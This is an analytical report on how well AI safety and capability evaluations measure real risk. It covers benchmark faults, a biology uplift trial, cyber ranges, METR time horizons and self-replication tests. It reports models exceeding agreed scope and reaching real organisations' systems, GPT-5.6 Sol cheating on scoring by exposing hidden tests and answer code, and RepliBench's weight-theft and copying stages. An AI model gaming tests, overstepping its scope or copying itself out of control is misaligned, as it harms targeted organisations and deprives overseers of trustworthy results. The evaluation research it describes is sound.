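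AISI's 122 runs in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the out-of-scope actions, contrast with Anthropic's own records. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its hacking test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of real organisations, the earliest in April, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic with a model that sometimes tries to evade oversight*.

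The rates, about one run in 12 for AISI and one in 47,000 for Anthropic, are not directly comparable because they count different things. AISI counted any action beyond the agreed scope. Anthropic counted only cases that reached real organisations, in tests that, unlike AISI's, should not have had internet access. AISI's runs revealed a tendency to exceed the agreed scope that Anthropic's count could not measure, while Anthropic's records covered far more runs than an outsider is likely to conduct. Anthropic blamed its incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular, its outside testing partner, about how to set up the tests, so bringing in an outsider can add a source of error as well as a check.

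OpenAI and SecureBio also got different results when they tested Astra's refusals in biology. In OpenAI's test, the model responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97% of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio used its own set of requests and found that Astra, with its safeguards in place, refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The results differ partly because OpenAI measures whether a response is safe under its policy, while SecureBio measures whether the model refused. SecureBio has noted that answers which aren't refusals vary in how risky they are. Still, OpenAI's figures alone don't show that an expert in biological risk would want the model to refuse more.

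In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic acted as outside testers for each other, each running its own safety tests on the other's public models and publishing the results. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. The exchange gave each company a fresh set of tests, but a competitor may not be impartial, and people were already using the models.

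For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about their use. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). A developer could not have reached a conclusion about all four companies from its own tests, because it lacks access to its rivals' internal models and confidential information.

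METR has also checked how developers reason from their evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Claude model, automating research and development. After reading the argument and some unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's estimate could still be right, but it concluded more than the evidence it gave could support, and additional test scores would not have exposed that problem.

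Small outside teams can also find faults in safeguards if they have enough access. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's October 2026 summary. OpenAI had already put great effort and computing power into its own tests of monitoring.

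Outsiders can't provide this kind of check if the developer finishes its safeguards too late. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's protections against misuse for hacking, and that further testing had confirmed the fix. AISI could not verify the final version. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI may well have been right, but only the company and its chosen testers could check.

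## Do capability tests measure real ability?

A capability test can show that a model is able to do a particular task under particular conditions. People usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model could help a beginner produce a virus or break into a well-run company. Premise 2, that established outside tests are valid, depends on how well the narrow result supports the broader conclusion. That support grew much stronger for hacking during 2026, but it is still weak for biology because the largest laboratory trial was too small to be conclusive and used models from mid-2025.

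### Three kinds of validity

The idea of validity comes from psychology, where testers try to measure things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the thing the tester wants to measure. Content validity is how well the tasks represent all the important aspects of that thing. Predictive validity is how well scores predict later performance, which for AI usually means performance outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats construct validity as the overall question, and content and predictive validity as ways of checking it.

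The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is SecureBio's set of virology questions, on which Astra scored far above human experts. Its construct validity depends on the claim the score is used to support. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard questions about virology experiments, but much weaker evidence that the model would enable a beginner to produce a virus, because no beginner takes part in the test. The test also leaves out manual skill and the organisation of weeks of work. Checking its predictive validity would require comparing models' scores with what people achieve in a real laboratory with those models' help.

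The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, has good construct validity only for claims about poorly defended networks. It leaves out the initial break-in and any defenders. Its predictive validity is hard to check because testers cannot attack strangers' networks to see whether the results carry over. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that models can breach live systems, but a single incident cannot show how well success on a simulated network predicts success on real ones.

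A failed test can also have poor construct validity. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the sections that simulate ordinary office computing, so the result showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

### Common weaknesses in published benchmarks

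A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. To find out how well researchers design benchmarks, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The team used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to discard off-topic papers, and 29 experts then kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its designers' conclusions.

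Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 27%, the designers took questions from readily available data, which can subtly distort scores. For example, if the problems come from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, and a good score won't predict how a model performs on larger ones. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

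Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define the ability precisely, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain the limits of any reused data. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, report statistical uncertainty, study the models' errors and justify the claim that the benchmark measures something important. Formatting is one unrelated skill that can affect scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for presenting a correct answer in the wrong format.

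The review's experts agreed only moderately when two of them judged the same paper. The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies develop privately, and its percentages don't apply directly to a simulation like The Last Ones. The percentages are more relevant to the list METR gave the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2024, which included several published benchmarks.

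### Faulty questions and wrong answers

One test on METR's list was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software without seeing the tests used to judge its work. OpenAI had already checked this benchmark once, in 2024, when it had expert engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, in which engineers examined the 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. One test rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another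 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

These faults make models look less capable than they are. Contamination makes them look more capable, because they have seen the test material during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the software's later release notes, which helped it guess a requirement that the problem didn't state. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all of them could reproduce parts of the official solutions or problem descriptions. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected real improvement in programming.

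OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing the new test too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

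The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories.

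Both tests are flawed partly because they reuse material from old software projects. Engineers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, not to judge other people's solutions. But tests that experts write from scratch can be just as faulty. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, nearly all of them unpublished. Its publisher is Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the organisation corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

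Individual errors had already affected published scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January, Epoch AI found its grading program had marked correct answers to one problem as wrong. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had each lost a point as a result, which is worth about two percentage points on the hardest tier, which then had 50 problems.

None of these benchmarks directly measures a danger, but a regulator that tied a capability threshold to any of them would have relied partly on errors. Overly strict scoring could hide a dangerous ability, while contamination could lead a developer to restrict a model for skills it does not have. Checking benchmarks is getting easier because newer models can help find the faults. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems by May, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers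 1-4*, and human reviewers then worked through the flagged problems.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Even a test with no faulty questions may not predict what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

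The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody told either group how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Yet leading models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, and the researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on the VCT.

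Both results can be right because they measure different things. An expert who writes a VCT question has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, explain it to the model, judge whether the answer makes sense and carry it out by hand. The trial found some evidence of trouble at each of these steps. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. During DNA assembly, models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and the AI group requested the right materials about as often as the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what careful laboratory work looks like.

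AI help did seem to get people further through the tasks, although it didn't help more of them finish. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21.

The trial's main comparison found no significant difference between success rates with and without AI, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be between just under 2% and about 17%. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of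 success.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that mid-2025 models did not give beginners an enormous advantage, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial has other limits. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members might welcome a reassuring result, was one of the funders, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main measure before they began. The biggest limit now is the trial's age. Astra came out more than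 a year after it, so the results don't show how much Astra would help a beginner. A high VCT score is a good reason to repeat the trial with current models, but it is much weaker evidence than a new trial would provide.

### What ten hacking attempts can show

Hacking tests come closer to the real activity, since real hacking is also done on a computer. But long simulations are expensive, so testers run them only a few times.

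Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be well above or below 30%. A standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, three or fewer would be just as rare. For the newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

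These intervals overlap so much that the two results alone do not show that the newer version was better. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a method suited to small samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each version. A real improvement is more likely given AISI's report that the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

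Even the first result shows that Mythos Preview could complete the attack, because a model is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by accident. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time if the true success rate is 30%, and about 30% of the time if it is 7%. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the next one.

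A success rate also depends on the computing budget. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models on its two simulations and found that performance kept rising with the budget, with no sign of levelling off. The success rate of three in ten is for a budget of 100 million tokens, and an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

The intervals account only for chance, not for how closely the simulation resembles a real company. AISI partly addressed this weakness by spending five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. It expected that no model released in 2026 would get through. In December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Although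 12 attempts are hardly more than ten, 12 successes give a much more useful interval, from about 74% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can break into a well-secured network by itself, although the simulation was still easier than some real networks. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that a misconfigured router let the model pose as a machine inside the network, so it could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. All twelve attempts succeeded, but the test was somewhat easier than AISI had intended.

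Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy may therefore understate the danger to less secure organisations.

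### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may be able to do many more tasks than it can do dependably. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives results for an agent based on GPT-5 that operates a computer. In ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Princeton researchers gave each model every task five times. One set of tasks required general research with a web browser and files, and the other simulated customer service for an airline. For each task, they calculated consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times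 in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Consistency was low for all the models. Over two years of new releases, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability also includes how well agents handle changed conditions and predict whether they will succeed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but a simple rewording of their instructions made many of them perform worse.

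Faulty questions affected this research as well. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On the full set, a wrong answer key could make an agent that was confident and correct look overconfident. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set-up on each, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's unbroken run on Zero Energy suggests that an agent can be very consistent even on a long and difficult task, at least when it is skilled enough.

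How much reliability matters to safety depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Under OpenAI's rule that one success in 16 trials counts as a pass, a model with a true success rate of 5% would pass 56% of the time. The rule is sensible if attackers can retry easily and unnoticed. It would make less sense in biology, where a beginner may spend weeks following bad advice before discovering it was wrong.

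In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of testing and to warn developers against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability. They also wanted developers to state whether a person would check the agent's work, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be useful to someone who catches its mistakes but unfit to work alone.

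## Do autonomy tests measure autonomy?

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of autonomy, is a good test of whether a model can finish a clearly specified software task without help. It is a much weaker guide to whether a model could run a research project or keep itself running outside its developer's control, the dangers that make people care about autonomy. During 2026 it also became imprecise for the strongest models, because METR had too few tasks that those models failed.

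### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. Its tasks take a skilled person between one second and 16 hours. Some came from RE-Bench and HCAST, two existing sets of problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 66 were new, shorter tasks. Each task is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can score the result. One example, given in emptysqua.re's review of the paper, is speeding up a Python program with graphics chips, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

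METR then times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary mean is five. If METR has no reliable timings for a task, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

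Next, METR connects the model to software that gives it tools and manages its work. METR adjusts this software on a few practice tasks, then gives the model six independent attempts at each task in a larger set. The original work used around eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers check the attempts for cheating, and the whole process takes at least a week or two.

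Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The curve is logistic, which means it is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, and it uses the logarithm of the time, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so p is one half.

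Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 makes a good example. On METR's first set of tasks, it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, as METR (2026) reported in January, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first figure is h. The second is enough to work out the slope:

- 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long as 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings.
- A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.
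- Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41 per doubling.

An eight-hour (480-minute) task is 0.73 doublings longer than the horizon. Multiplying 0.73 by the slope gives 0.30, and 1 / (1 + e^0.30) is about 0.43, so the curve predicts that Opus 4.5 will succeed on about 43% of eight-hour tasks.

With this slope, each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so the model can still complete some tasks longer than its horizon. If the curve held at 40 hours, Opus 4.5 would complete 22% of tasks that long, but the set contained none.

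The horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can keep working, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long list of short jobs does not count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could share the work.

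### Whether 50% is too low a bar

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators thought the model had outgrown the test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a success rate of 50%, which he considered arbitrary. He objected that a company would not keep an employee who failed half the time, and argued that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if the required rate were 80% or 95%.

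Asked about higher success rates, METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. Opus 4.5's curve, for example, reaches 99% at tasks that take a person about seven seconds, so the result would depend largely on whether a few trivial tasks contained errors. METR also points out that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend.

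This answer works for the rate of progress but not for what a model can do today. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon was less than a tenth of that, so the 289-minute figure badly overstates the length of job that people could safely hand over to it.

A model can consistently succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it could do would therefore have found it more dependable than the 50% figure suggests.

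### Too few long tasks

METR can bracket a model's ability only if it has some tasks that the model completes and others that it doesn't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models couldn't complete. Its expanded set, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and had estimated the times for the rest.

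Because the curve is shallow, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the time horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 55% of 289-minute tasks instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have been about 407 minutes, or 41% longer. Two more successes among 31 long tasks would raise the success rate by six percentage points.

METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, or roughly two to 21 hours. On the expanded task set, the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 170 and 729. Estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models were the same, so these changes came mainly from the new choice of tasks and from chance.

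In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. That is small compared with the intervals, but if the horizon were used as a threshold, a similar correction could move a model back below it even though the model hadn't changed.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 showed how imprecise the measure had become. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, but the interval ran from five hours to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, did not take the figure literally either, because there were few very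 long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task set as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the results. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. The new tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but it again had to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive,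 so this weakness will probably get worse as models improve.

The trend is better supported than any single figure. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR found a doubling time of 131 days on the expanded task set, compared with 165 days on the first set, and Faisal gives about 3.6 months for the November update. The pace depends on the choice of tasks, but horizons grew exponentially in every version.

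Forecasts based on the trend have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. The November figure was already close to 40 hours, although METR had changed the tasks since the forecast. METR acknowledges that growth could eventually level off, but says nobody could estimate the ceiling from data that show no slowing.

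### Scoring a model that cheats

Automatic scoring programs can usually check only the final result, so a model may score well without doing the work. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol did both in June 2026. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

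That is why METR did not trust its estimates of Sol's horizon, which depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

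METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model did the assigned work, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it never showed. Leaving out these attempts discards results from several of the long tasks most useful for measuring Sol's limits, because Sol cheated on them. Without those results, the interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

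A better scoring rule would not solve this, because cheating also depends on how the task and its instructions are worded. METR could rewrite the instructions and run the test again, but if Sol then stopped cheating, the new result would describe its behavior under those instructions. Sol might still cheat if an employer gave it a vaguer version of the same job. The time horizon is meant to measure capability, but for a model like Sol it partly measures its tendency to cheat.

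For official guidance, this means that a reported horizon is incomplete unless the tester also states how many attempts it judged to be cheating and how it scored them. Otherwise, two competent evaluators could test the same model on the same tasks and publish figures that differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Tidy tasks and open-ended work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so unrealistic, and its sample of human workers so small and biased, that we can learn almost nothing from its chart about whether AI will replace or endanger people.

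Much of his case about realism comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. Because a program scores every task, there is little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. The agents never have to cooperate or compete with other agents. They rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and says agents did worse on the messier ones.

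The objection about human workers is less serious for the trend in METR's horizons than for their length. If METR's contractors were twice as slow as typical professionals, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same rate. METR says its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows a project, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. But a bias that grew with task length would also distort the trend, and METR has the fewest timings for its longest tasks.

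There is direct evidence that automatic scoring is too generous. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject code that people write, so not all of these rejections reflect a weakness specific to AI, but passing the tests was clearly not enough to make the code usable.

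A stricter check is to give agents a problem with no answer key. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who knew the problems as well as anyone, then graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training.

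The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but did not make substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. METR's tasks mostly measure the part of the work that the agents did well, so an agent can have a long time horizon and still fail at the research itself.

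Two papers are a small sample, and authors might judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. Astra is also newer than both models. But METR's November update, which included Astra's generation, supports the same conclusion. METR added tasks that require judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

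One likely reason is how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Developers can easily apply this to coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but not to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. Models would then improve fastest on the kind of task that is easiest to put in a test. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers behind the study of agents' reliability, welcomed METR's new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

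Even among tasks with clear answers, horizons differ widely by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, with less robust data. It found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A regulator should therefore not assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon in software can do 12 hours' worth of work in a biology laboratory.

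### What developers measure in their own work

Developers can study autonomy by observing how agents handle real work assigned by company staff, which outsiders usually cannot do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

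These averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. An automatic score would miss some of those mistakes.

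In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that figures like these refute the famous charts. He compared real-world data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. He found that the extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because he used horizons that others inferred from an index rather than METR's measurements.

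As a rough check, METR's formula puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, if the two groups of OpenAI tasks stand for jobs of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Both are far below the working week that METR's tasks give for Astra, but the increase implies a doubling time of about five months, which is not much longer than METR's. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points per month cannot support precise conclusions, especially about tasks much shorter than two hours, but they suggest that METR and Naam may both be right about growth. OpenAI's agents improved quickly at long tasks they had usually failed, but much less at completing shorter ones reliably.

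Some of the difference in level arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them two hours might take METR's freelancers a day. The rest probably arises because real work is messier than test tasks. A developer's internal success rate is better evidence of how much of its research it can hand over to AI, while METR's horizon is better for comparing models from different companies, because METR gives every model the same tasks.

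Claude led 26% of research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Claude still does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The index also counts work without measuring its importance. If Claude led many routine jobs while people made the few decisions that shaped the next model, the share could be high even if research was barely faster.

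METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether research there had become faster. They concluded in November that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic has committed to stronger protections once AI speeds up its research enough to make two years' progress in one, and it had said in August that its models had not reached that level. METR's range includes that level, so the study could not rule out that Anthropic had reached it.

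This addresses the question people want answered more directly than any time horizon does, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version because the company considered it proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's time horizon measures AI research only indirectly, but anyone can inspect its data and analysis code, and critics like Marcus and Witkin can argue with it in detail.

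### Self-replication

None of these measures tests self-replication, the danger that METR's founders began with. AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tests it more directly by breaking it into four stages: obtaining resources, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying them to new computers, and staying in operation there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, it had that chance in only nine. Models could rent computers from cloud providers and write self-spreading programs, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would keep running.

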